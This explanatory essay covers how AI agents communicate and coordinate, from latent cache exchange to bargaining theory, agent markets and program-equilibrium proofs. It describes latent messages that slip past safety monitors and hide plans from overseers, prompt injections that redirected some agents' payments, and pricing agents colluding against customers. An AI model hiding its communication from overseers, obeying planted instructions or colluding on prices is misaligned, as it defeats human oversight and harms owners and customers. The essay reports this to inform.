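A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100,000. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens. Researchers have measured human speech at 35 to 40 bits a second, so a person would need about half an hour to convey that much. A cache can hold even more. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, stores about 1.2 million bits in its cache for each token it reads.

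However, the model computes its cache from the text by fixed rules, so the cache for a 1,000-token text takes up 1.2 billion bits but contains no more information than the text's own 17,000 bits. Anyone with the same model and text could recompute the cache. Sending it is useful because it saves the receiver from rereading the text or repeating the sender's reasoning.

Text can still lose useful information. When a model picks one token, it discards the alternatives and their probabilities, as Liu (2026) points out in *Beyond tokens*, a survey of the field. For example, an agent that writes "Tuesday" may have given "Thursday" almost the same probability. It could mention both days in a longer message, but it would have to know that the doubt matters.

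Caches are also slow to send over ordinary connections. A model that writes 78 tokens a second takes about 13 seconds to write a 1,000-token message. Sending a Qwen3-4B cache for the same number of tokens takes about 12 seconds at 100 megabits a second, and about a tenth of a second at 10 gigabits. The method therefore suits agents in the same data centre much better than agents at different companies.

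### Translating one model's cache for another

Models that developers train separately represent the same text with different numbers. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a network called a fuser to translate between them. Both models read the same question. For each layer *n* of the receiving model, the fuser *F*<sub>n</sub> combines the receiver's cache *C*<sub>n</sub> with the sender's cache *S*<sub>n</sub> from a matching layer, and the receiver uses

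*C*<sub>n</sub> + *F*<sub>n</sub>(*C*<sub>n</sub>, *S*<sub>n</sub>).

The fuser also learns which layers to leave alone. Neither model changes during training.

In the main experiment, the small model Qwen3-0.6B received help from one of three other models, including Meta's Llama 3.2, which has a different design. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, exchanging caches gave average scores 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher than exchanging text, and was 1.5 to 14 times as fast. In the 14-fold case, the sender tended to ignore its instructions and write far too much text.

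Much of the gain in accuracy probably came from training the fuser. On school science questions, Qwen3-0.6B scored 41.0% alone, 49.5% with text from Qwen2.5-0.5B and 54.5% with Qwen2.5-0.5B's cache. But it still scored 52.5% when the fuser combined its cache with that of an identical copy, which had no additional information to contribute. The text exchange had no comparable training.

The gain in speed depends on how much of the work is communication. In one test, the sender spent 1,312 of the 1,596 milliseconds writing its message, and the fuser replaced that step with one that took 90 milliseconds. In OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, messages may have been only a small part of what the agents wrote. If so, sending them instantly would have saved little time.

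### Teams that think without writing

Copies of one model can exchange internal states without a translator. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams from copies of a Qwen3 or Llama 3 model. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in turn. Each agent fed its last vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, did this for up to 80 steps, and then passed its cache to the next agent. Only the solver wrote text.

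Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, these teams scored on average 2.8% to 4.6% higher than teams that exchanged text, and worked about four times as fast. The often-quoted gain of 14.6% is over a single model. On difficult science questions, one copy of Qwen3-8B got 39.9% right in 813 seconds, a team using text got 43.4% in 5,771 seconds, and a team using caches got 45.5% in 854 seconds. The agents using caches wrote out neither their messages nor their reasoning, so this speedup doesn't measure the effect of communication alone.

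Cache-to-Cache has a serious limitation for teamwork. Both models must read the same text, but agents usually need to communicate because they have read different things. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, dealt with this by sending a summary of what the receiver lacks, which was 8.5 times as fast as exchanging text. In separate tests where both models read the same text, a 13-megabyte version of their translator could be more accurate than the 956-megabyte one in Cache-to-Cache.

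In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models different parts of the evidence for each question. They tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model on five sets of questions. Their method of exchanging internal states averaged 52.4 points, against 48.9 for text, though text did better on one of the five sets.

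Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained translators first to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built for itself, and then to help it answer. When the receiver was not given the question, it solved 64% to 82% of a set of competition mathematics problems with this method, compared with at most 3% with Cache-to-Cache. The method also usually beat text, but the text baseline was weak, since the sender could have copied out the question.

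| Experiment | Models | Accuracy compared with text | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Different sizes and designs | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher | 1.5 to 14 times |
| Zou and colleagues | Copies of one model | 2.8% to 4.6% higher | 4 to 4.3 times |
| Liu and colleagues | Same and different designs | 3.5 points higher | 6.8 times |
| Chen and colleagues, question visible | Qwen3 models of three sizes | Higher on the three tests used in training, mixed on three others | Less computing, time not given |

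These models were all small, with at most 14 billion weights, and most of the tasks were short questions with known answers. The agents shared a goal, and no human team took the same tests.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

A message can improve an answer even if its content is irrelevant, for example by giving the receiver more computation. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) tested for this effect in Zou and colleagues' method by replacing each message with one the sender had produced for a different question.

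On competition mathematics, the right message raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points, and the wrong one still raised it by 8.3. For Qwen3-8B, the gains were 10 and 8.1 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The tests used only 60 and 40 questions respectively, so exactly how much of the gain came from the message's content is uncertain. But a large part of the apparent benefit of communicating may not depend on what the agents communicate.

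A similar doubt applies to *Cache-to-Cache*. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) measures how much a perfect judge could gain by choosing between a model's own answer and its answer after a message. As a control, the experiment shuffled the answer options or supplied a message about another question. With the number of changed answers held equal, the judge could gain less from the control than from real text messages in all seven sets of questions, but more from the control than from Cache-to-Cache in four of them.

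Other hidden messages clearly carry content. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. In one test, the message for the same example raised the receiver's accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, while a message from another example raised it only to 9.3%. When the experimenters changed which fact the sender had, the receiver changed its answer 89% of the time. Vectors can therefore convey specific facts, but a higher score alone doesn't show that they did.

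### Copying and merging weights

At the extreme, agents don't need to tell each other anything because they already share the knowledge. A model with eight billion sixteen-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 seconds. Patel's all-AI company depends on this kind of copying, though the copies would still have to share whatever they learned afterwards.

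Merging weights is one way they might do so. If two copies start with weights *w*, and further training changes them by *a* and *b*, the simplest merged model has weights

*w* + *a* + *b*.

Merging two copies of a model can work well when the changes from their training barely interfere. But if one copy's training raises a weight by 0.2 and the other's lowers it by 0.2, the merged weight is unchanged, and the model may lose what both copies learned. Merging is even harder for models trained separately from scratch, because units with the same function may be in different positions, so averaging the weights mixes unrelated units.

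Developers already use a form of merging when they train large models. Many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, calculate changes to its weights from different examples, and average those changes before the next step, so the copies stay identical. Agents could in principle pool what they learn at work in a similar way. Somebody would have to check what they had learned first, since a bad habit is much harder to find in billions of weights than in a page of notes.

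### Private codes and hidden errors

The lack of a common code is a practical obstacle. If every model needs a separate translator for every other, *n* models need *n*(*n* − 1) translators, or 90 for ten models. Translating into and out of one shared code would take only 20, but nobody has established such a code, and every language model can already read English. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a method that blends caches without training a translator. But the caches must have matching dimensions, and the experiments used only Qwen3 models.

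All these methods also need access to the internal states of both models. Researchers have that access when a model's weights are public, but companies don't give it to customers for their best models. Agents from rival companies will therefore probably keep using text, while copies of one model under one owner face few of these obstacles.

Errors can pass through a cache without anyone noticing. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the sender misunderstood the question and its cache misled the receiver. Text can mislead too, but a reviewer can point to the false sentence. According to *LCGuard* (2026), safety systems usually check what agents write and which tools they use, so they miss private information that passes through shared caches. *LCGuard* proposes altering the caches so that other agents can recover less of it. The way agents communicate doesn't affect checks on the finished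 work, such as using Lean to reject a false proof.

People cannot read the messages either, so it is harder to find out why a team failed or whether it is planning something its owner would forbid. Microsoft's draft code of conduct bans its models from reasoning or communicating in neuralese, according to *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026).

One reply is to translate the messages back into words, as Zou and colleagues do with a "debug mode", though the translation may leave out whatever the reviewer most needs to know. *HyLaT* (2026) instead has agents send text alongside vectors. People can read the text, but they can't be sure it covers everything important in the vectors.

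Ordinary text is not always clear to outsiders either. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes groups of ten agents that had to name six objects with no distinguishing features. The agents used words such as "red" and "green", although the objects had no colours. Two agents in the same group chose the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents in different groups. An outsider would recognise every word in their messages and still not know what the agents meant. But a reader can search the messages, compare them with what the agents did and gradually learn the local meanings.

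### No known large team works this way

Liu and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that deployed agent teams coordinate only in natural language. In December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents were talking to each other in neuralese, but Scribner notes that he did not say which agents or how many. The public evidence of agents exchanging internal states still comes from controlled experiments.

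Reports about OpenAI's Astra model concern how a single agent reasons. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the model's reported design could let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. That would make the agent harder to monitor, but it could still write to other agents in plain English.

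## Agents bargaining for different owners

Agents that work for different owners will mostly have to deal with each other in ordinary language, and they may have good reason not to tell the truth. A buyer's agent gains by hiding the most its owner would pay, and a seller's agent gains by hiding the least its owner would accept. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes and rebuilt SQLite shared one goal, so they never had this problem.

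### Why firms might shrink

Some economists think agents could move much work out of firms and into markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that agents may soon do most of the work behind Coase's transaction costs very cheaply. An agent could ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once. It could also start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026, since its time costs almost nothing. A company that keeps a department only because hiring outsiders is too much trouble might then close it.

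Agents could also make new kinds of market practical. In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as job-seekers and employers, so that no job-seeker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The method requires everyone to rank all their options. Few people would rank a thousand jobs, but an agent that knew its owner's tastes could do it for them.

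Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to change what they make themselves and what they buy, but they don't predict whether firms will grow or shrink. Klein and Wieczorek predict smaller firms in fast-changing fields such as medicine, law and software. A large firm in these fields has to keep all its own methods current, whereas a specialist supplier can spread the cost of updating its methods over many clients.

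Klein and Wieczorek's prediction depends on how fast the cost of checking grows with the number of suppliers. If it grows with the square root of that number, a job with sixteen suppliers costs four times as much to check as a job with one. But if somebody has to check that each supplier's part fits every other part, there are 120 pairs to examine for sixteen suppliers. They also expect large firms to survive where production needs a lot of capital or regulation is heavy. Patel's forecast of much larger firms relies instead on costs falling inside the company.

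*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains why a firm might outsource much of its work and still keep the responsibility. An accounting firm can buy a service that extracts figures from documents, because mistakes are easy to find and the supplier can accept the blame for them. But it will want to keep the final sign-off on an audit, because a bad audit is hard to detect and the auditor can't pass the responsibility on. If the paper is right, agents will make many firms smaller without replacing them.

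### Why some worthwhile deals fail

Even free and instant bargaining would not produce every deal worth making. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, when one buyer and one seller bargain over a single item, no way of bargaining can guarantee a sale whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. They assumed that each side knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other side's possible values are. The two ranges of values overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal makes sense. They also assumed that both sides care only about their expected gain, that either can walk away, and that no outsider adds money.

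Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side submits a price in secret, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. A buyer who values the item at 0.9 and expects the seller to be honest gains 0.2025 on average by bidding 0.9. If he bids 0.6, he buys less often but pays less, and his average gain rises to 0.27. He therefore has a reason to understate his value, just as the seller has a reason to overstate her cost.

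If each side allows for the other's exaggeration, a buyer who values an item at *v* might bid 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller who values it at *c* might ask for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. Neither could then do better by changing strategy alone. But they trade only when *v* is at least 1/4 higher than *c*. If the item is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, the buyer bids about 0.48, the seller asks for about 0.58, and they miss a deal at 0.55 that would have benefited both.

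Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other method does better on average in this example. If the two always traded when *v* was higher than *c*, their expected joint gain would be 1/6. When the gap *g* between value and cost has to be at least 1/4, the expected gain is

∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64,

or about 84% of what is possible. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but lose only 16% of the gains, because the deals they miss are the least valuable ones.

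Faster communication does not recover the rest. If two agents exchange a million offers in a second, each could instead give its whole strategy to a neutral computer, which would play out the negotiation and announce the result. The exchange is therefore equivalent to one report from each side, and each side has the same incentive to misreport as before.

Patience may not help either, although Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to bargain for longer than people can. People who badly want something tend to settle early, which shows that they value it highly. If an agent loses nothing by waiting, its willingness to wait shows nothing about its owner.

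The limit no longer applies if one of the assumptions fails. Two agents with the same owner, such as the workers in Wei Dai's company, can tell each other the truth. An outsider could pay a subsidy that makes honesty worthwhile, or an agent could prove what the item is worth to its owner. Agents might also be able to commit themselves through code the other side can read.

### More traders and more messages

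The loss also shrinks quickly as more people trade the same good. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams showed in 1994 that, in markets where many buyers and sellers submit prices, the share of the gains lost is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of traders on each side. A trader in a large market rarely affects the price, so exaggerating mostly risks losing a deal. If this rule held starting from one buyer and one seller, the 16% loss would fall to 4% with two of each, and to less than 0.2% with ten of each.

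The best argument for agents in markets is probably that they can find more sellers. Two agents gain little by haggling faster, but an agent that finds ten sellers instead of one can make the market much more competitive. This works only if the sellers offer more or less the same thing, as with wheat or cloud storage. A company that needs a specialised machine may have only one suitable supplier, however widely its agent searches.

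Easier search also creates work for whoever receives the messages. If a thousand job-seekers each apply to ten of a hundred employers, each employer gets a hundred applications on average. If their agents apply everywhere, each employer gets a thousand, but there are no more jobs than before. The employers' own agents can read all of these, but employers can no longer take an application as a sign that somebody particularly wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI systems for reading their pages.

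Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. Price differences between shops largely survived the arrival of the internet, although many economists had expected easy comparison to remove most of them.

### Microsoft's simulated market

In practice, agents may not take advantage of how easily they can search. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which agents for customers dealt with agents for Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and amenities such as parking, received offers and paid for one.

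An order was worth twice its usual price to the customer if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. A meal that usually cost $10 was therefore worth $20 if it met them all, so a customer who paid $9 for it gained $11. If the restaurant lacked the live music she had asked for, she lost the $9.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. Agents based on the leading commercial models also did fairly well when they had to search for themselves. They beat a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored amenities, so asking questions helped. But Bansal and colleagues compared the agents only with fixed rules like this one, not with people ordering their own meals.

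Giving agents more options made the results worse. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better as a result. The difficulty for these agents was judging the options, which faster communication does not make easier.

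The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose a contractor and took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are alike, but with more search results, more of the early offers came from unsuitable businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why having more options led to worse results.

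A restaurant whose customers behave like this has more reason to speed up its replies than to improve its food or cut its prices. Restaurants would then race each other on speed, as high-frequency traders do. The marketplace might prevent this in a similar way to a financial exchange, by delivering offers in batches.

Some businesses in the simulation tried to cheat by putting fake awards, invented reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants in their descriptions. Others used *prompt injection*, planting text that looks like an instruction to the agent reading it. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most also failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the strongest injections sometimes worked. Injections often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. All of these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may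 be harder to fool, but some customers will always use old or cheap agents.

### Trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents on trading real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, took less than ten minutes each to tell Claude what they would like to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack workspace without consulting their owners again. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The owners then met to exchange the goods.

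The company ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which matters when the median price was $12. In one pair of runs, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

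A better price for one owner is a worse price for another, so this advantage doesn't make the market more efficient. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. A weaker agent might have missed some of these deals, while others may have gone to Opus instead of somebody else's agent.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those owners had set. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues that also found large differences in how well models bargain. An owner may therefore lose money without ever finding out, even with a loyal agent, because the other side's agent is more capable.

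People didn't haggle for themselves in any of the four markets, so the trial can't show whether the agents got better results than their owners would have. The agents did save their owners time, since few people could negotiate several sales in ten minutes. Nobody knows how many worthwhile deals the agents missed. The owners were also colleagues who would see each other again, which gave them a strong reason to hand over what their agents had promised, whereas strangers would need some other reason.

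In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Agents then traded the books on their behalf. When an agent and its owner ranked the same ten books, they agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Faster communication between agents would not have given them more information about their owners.

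Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which agents search an infinite number of candidates for the best partner, but each agent represents its owner slightly inaccurately. If a good match depends on enough different characteristics, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the agents.

Owners may also deliberately give their agents aims that differ from their own. Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less keen to reach agreement than they are. Suppose two owners have $100 to divide. An agent that refuses anything below $60 will get $60 from an agent that accepts any positive amount. But if both owners use agents that insist on $60, they make no deal and get nothing. People can hire stubborn negotiators too, but developers can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely. Hadfield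 and Koh warn that this could start a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade.

### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Agents with rival owners sometimes coordinate very well, at the expense of the owners' customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulation. Each program tried prices at random and gradually favoured the ones that had earned it the most. The programs could see each other's past prices but could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

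In the main version, with two firms and a production cost of 1 per unit, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. This response suggests that the programs had learned to collude, rather than just failed to learn how to compete.

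These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be far too slow and expensive in most real markets. Language models seem to need much less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave GPT-4 agents a similar pricing task, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their prompts greatly affected how high prices went. The agents seemed to keep prices up partly to avoid a price war.

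Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues studied margins at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices.

Faster communication can make it easier for sellers to coordinate on high prices. Suppose that two shops charge high prices and split a daily profit of $100 evenly. If one of them cuts its price slightly, it takes almost all the customers and earns about $50 a day more until the other responds. If the other shop checks prices once a week, the cut brings in up to $350, enough to make up for a week-long price war in which neither earns anything. If the other shop uses a program that responds within a minute,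 the cut brings in about three cents, far too little to make up for the same price war.

Customers' agents could push prices down by comparing every seller and switching at once. Nobody has shown whether this effect would be stronger than that of collusion between sellers' agents. Most of the experiments have only a few sellers and stable conditions, which make collusion easier. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility that an AI company could sell pricing agents that are good at keeping prices high together. This would be hard to address under competition law, which mainly prohibits agreements between firms, because the programs in these experiments never made an agreement.

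### Legal institutions for agents

Markets between people rely heavily on law, and Hadfield and Koh argue that markets between agents will need their own version of it, including legal identity. A customer can sue a company because the company has a registered name and address. States have long created such identities. In the fourth century BC, the Qin dynasty in China gave people surnames, partly to tax them. AI agents have no such identity, so an agent that breaks a contract could disappear and return under another name. Shahidi and colleagues describe possible remedies, including digital identity documents and iris scans that prove an account belongs to a unique person, though that person could still log in and then start an agent.

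It is also unclear who should pay when an agent causes harm. *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) reports that Meta's AI arranged a sale for a Facebook Marketplace seller and gave out his pickup address, and the buyer then turned up at his home unexpectedly. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but the outcome could have been worse.

Hadfield and Koh consider a law requiring every agent to have a registered owner who answers for everything it does. However, courts seldom hold people liable for harm that they could neither foresee nor prevent. The law also usually limits an employer's responsibility to what a human agent had the authority to do. An owner who tells an AI agent only to make $1 million has given it very broad authority and may have little idea how the agent will use it.

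Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person, as it treats a company. Other parties could then sue the agent, which would need its own property for a court to seize. But an agent with $10,000 cannot pay for $1 million of damage, so its developer, its owner or an insurer would probably have to cover the rest. According to Shahidi and colleagues, the European Union's 2024 directive on defective products instead extends product liability to software and later updates, which places more of the risk on the companies that make agents.

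Reputation can help enforce promises without courts. Medieval merchants kept records of cheats and refused to trade with them, long before governments regulated most commerce. Agents could check such records instantly, but somebody would have to decide what the records should contain. A permanent blacklist might exclude an agent for one accidental breach. Most customers may also choose the few agents that have been trading longest, because those agents have the longest records. The system would fail if agents could erase or falsify their own records.

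Governments might also license agents for work such as law and finance, as they license people, and allow these agents to trade only on platforms that record what they do. Hadfield and Koh argue that regulators can't judge an advanced AI model properly without knowing how the company trained it, whereas they can test a finished car without seeing the factory. Companies usually keep their training methods secret, so the law would have to give regulators access.

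*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments and developers can choose how closely to connect agent markets to the rest of the economy. A barrier between them could stop something like the flash crash from spreading, though it would also block some useful trade.

Some legal work could run at machine speed. A computer can confirm in moments that an agent has a registered owner, that a payment has arrived or that a program passes an agreed test. Disputes over whether a design was good enough or a consultant's advice was careless are much harder to settle. Two agents could each produce a thousand pages of argument within minutes, but their owners would still need a judge they both trust.

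## Agreements between programs that can read each other's code

Courts and reputations give people reasons to keep a promise, but neither lets one person see what another intends. A software owner can share the code that will make the decision. If AI agents could check each other's code, they might make agreements that people can't, even when their owners want different things.

### How the Maghribi traders dealt with cheats

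The best-known account of people managing without strong courts concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo often had another trader sell his goods in Palermo. That trader could report a lower price than he received and keep the difference, because the merchant was too far away to know.

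Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members hired only each other and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. Suppose an agent earns 5 dinars a year from each of ten merchants and has a chance to steal 40 dinars from one of them. If only the victim stops hiring him, he takes eight years to lose as much as he stole, but if all ten stop, he loses that much within a year. In Greif's model, merchants also have a selfish reason to join the boycott. A known cheat has less future work to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

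Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They pointed out that the traders used Jewish courts and could also turn to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They accepted that some of the traders relied on a network of trusted associates, but found no evidence of a closed coalition. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He argued that the issue was whether courts could keep a distant agent honest, and he counted only four disputes between merchants and agents in the studies his critics cited. That count is weak evidence, because the threat of a court case can work without anyone going to court, and because most of the surviving documents are letters. The traders probably relied on both reputation and law, but nobody can now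 measure how much they relied on each.

Edwards and Ogilvie note that a boycott works only if news of cheating reaches everyone quickly and accurately. Faster messages between AI agents would help only with speed. When Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzlement, he complained that nobody in the region would do business with him. According to a historian whom Greif quotes, he cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network.

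### A promise in the form of a program

Reputation matters only to someone who expects to do more business. In the one-shot *prisoner's dilemma*, two players meet once, and each chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each.

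In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 point. The two players can therefore cooperate in a single meeting, with no court and no reputation to protect. They exchange code only once, so the speed of communication hardly matters.

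This kind of cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the programs will defect if one contains an extra comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. Programs written separately by two companies would never match. A program could accept a list of approved texts instead, but somebody would have to examine each one in advance. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also note that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, so visible code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

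### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program could run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs tried this, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using proofs. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

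The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then the system can also prove the statement itself.

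If the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" has a proof, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs find that proof and cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, not on their exact text, so it still works if they are written in different programming languages.

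The same logic can also lead programs to defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. It sounds more trusting than FairBot, but two copies with enough time to search for a proof will defect against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this program meets a version of FairBot. Although each program is only a few lines long, the question wasn't answered until 2026, by Duclaux and colleagues.

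FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which earns it 3 points when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, before it cooperates, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate, so an owner whose agent was one of those would do badly against it.

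Real programs can't search for proofs forever. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a program cooperates unless it finds a proof of up to ten characters that the other program will defect. It cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof that short can show this. Longer proofs quickly become too numerous to try one by one. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10<sup>34</sup> texts of 20 characters, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 300 million years. Better search methods avoid most of this work, and AI can now find very long proofs in mathematics. Faster computation would help with this search much more than faster communication would.

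### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) proposed a more radical kind of agreement. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which leaves them with employees who have their own aims. Two AIs could merge without the latter problem by building a third AI to pursue a compromise between their aims and giving it everything they own. Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might eventually merge into one. He returned to the idea in 2019 in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, where he distinguished such a merger from a company of AI copies, whose workers serve the same person from the start.

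Suppose each AI has a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a score. If the scores are *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub>, the new AI would try to maximise

*w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *w* is the weight that the two agree to give the first AI's aims.

A weighted average can give one AI everything it wants and the other nothing. Suppose the first AI scores one point for each acre of forest, and the second scores two points for each acre of solar panels. With equal weights, the new AI would cover all the land with solar panels. If the first AI's weight, *w*, rose above 2/3, it would plant forest everywhere. For both to get something, each extra acre would have to be worth fewer points than the one before, or the two would have to agree on how to divide the land. The AIs would also have to bargain over *w*, and each might gain by misreporting its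 aims or its strength, as buyers and sellers gain by hiding what they would pay or accept.

Today's language models also have no separate utility function to extract and average, as *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out. Their aims, so far as they have any, are spread through billions of weights. Where agents work for people, their owners would also have to agree to hand over their property. An agent that its owner can correct or switch off could not easily merge with one that answers to somebody else.

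### When the code shown is not the code that runs

All these agreements fail if an owner can show one program and run another. Barasz and colleagues call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most artificial part of their setup. Critch and colleagues also assume that each side can see how the other really works.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, let *q* be the chance that a player who shows a matching program secretly runs one that defects. Trusting the match earns 3(1 − *q*) points on average, which exceeds the 1 point from mutual defection only if *q* is below 2/3. But if deception carries no penalty, a player who deceives a trusting opponent gets 5 points instead of 3. Both players have this incentive, so neither should expect *q* to stay low. Without a way to verify which program is running, they face the original dilemma again.

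Imperfect verification can be enough if the temptation is small. Suppose an inspection catches a deceiver with probability *v*, and that both sides then defect. Deceiving is worth

5(1 − *v*) + *v* = 5 − 4*v*,

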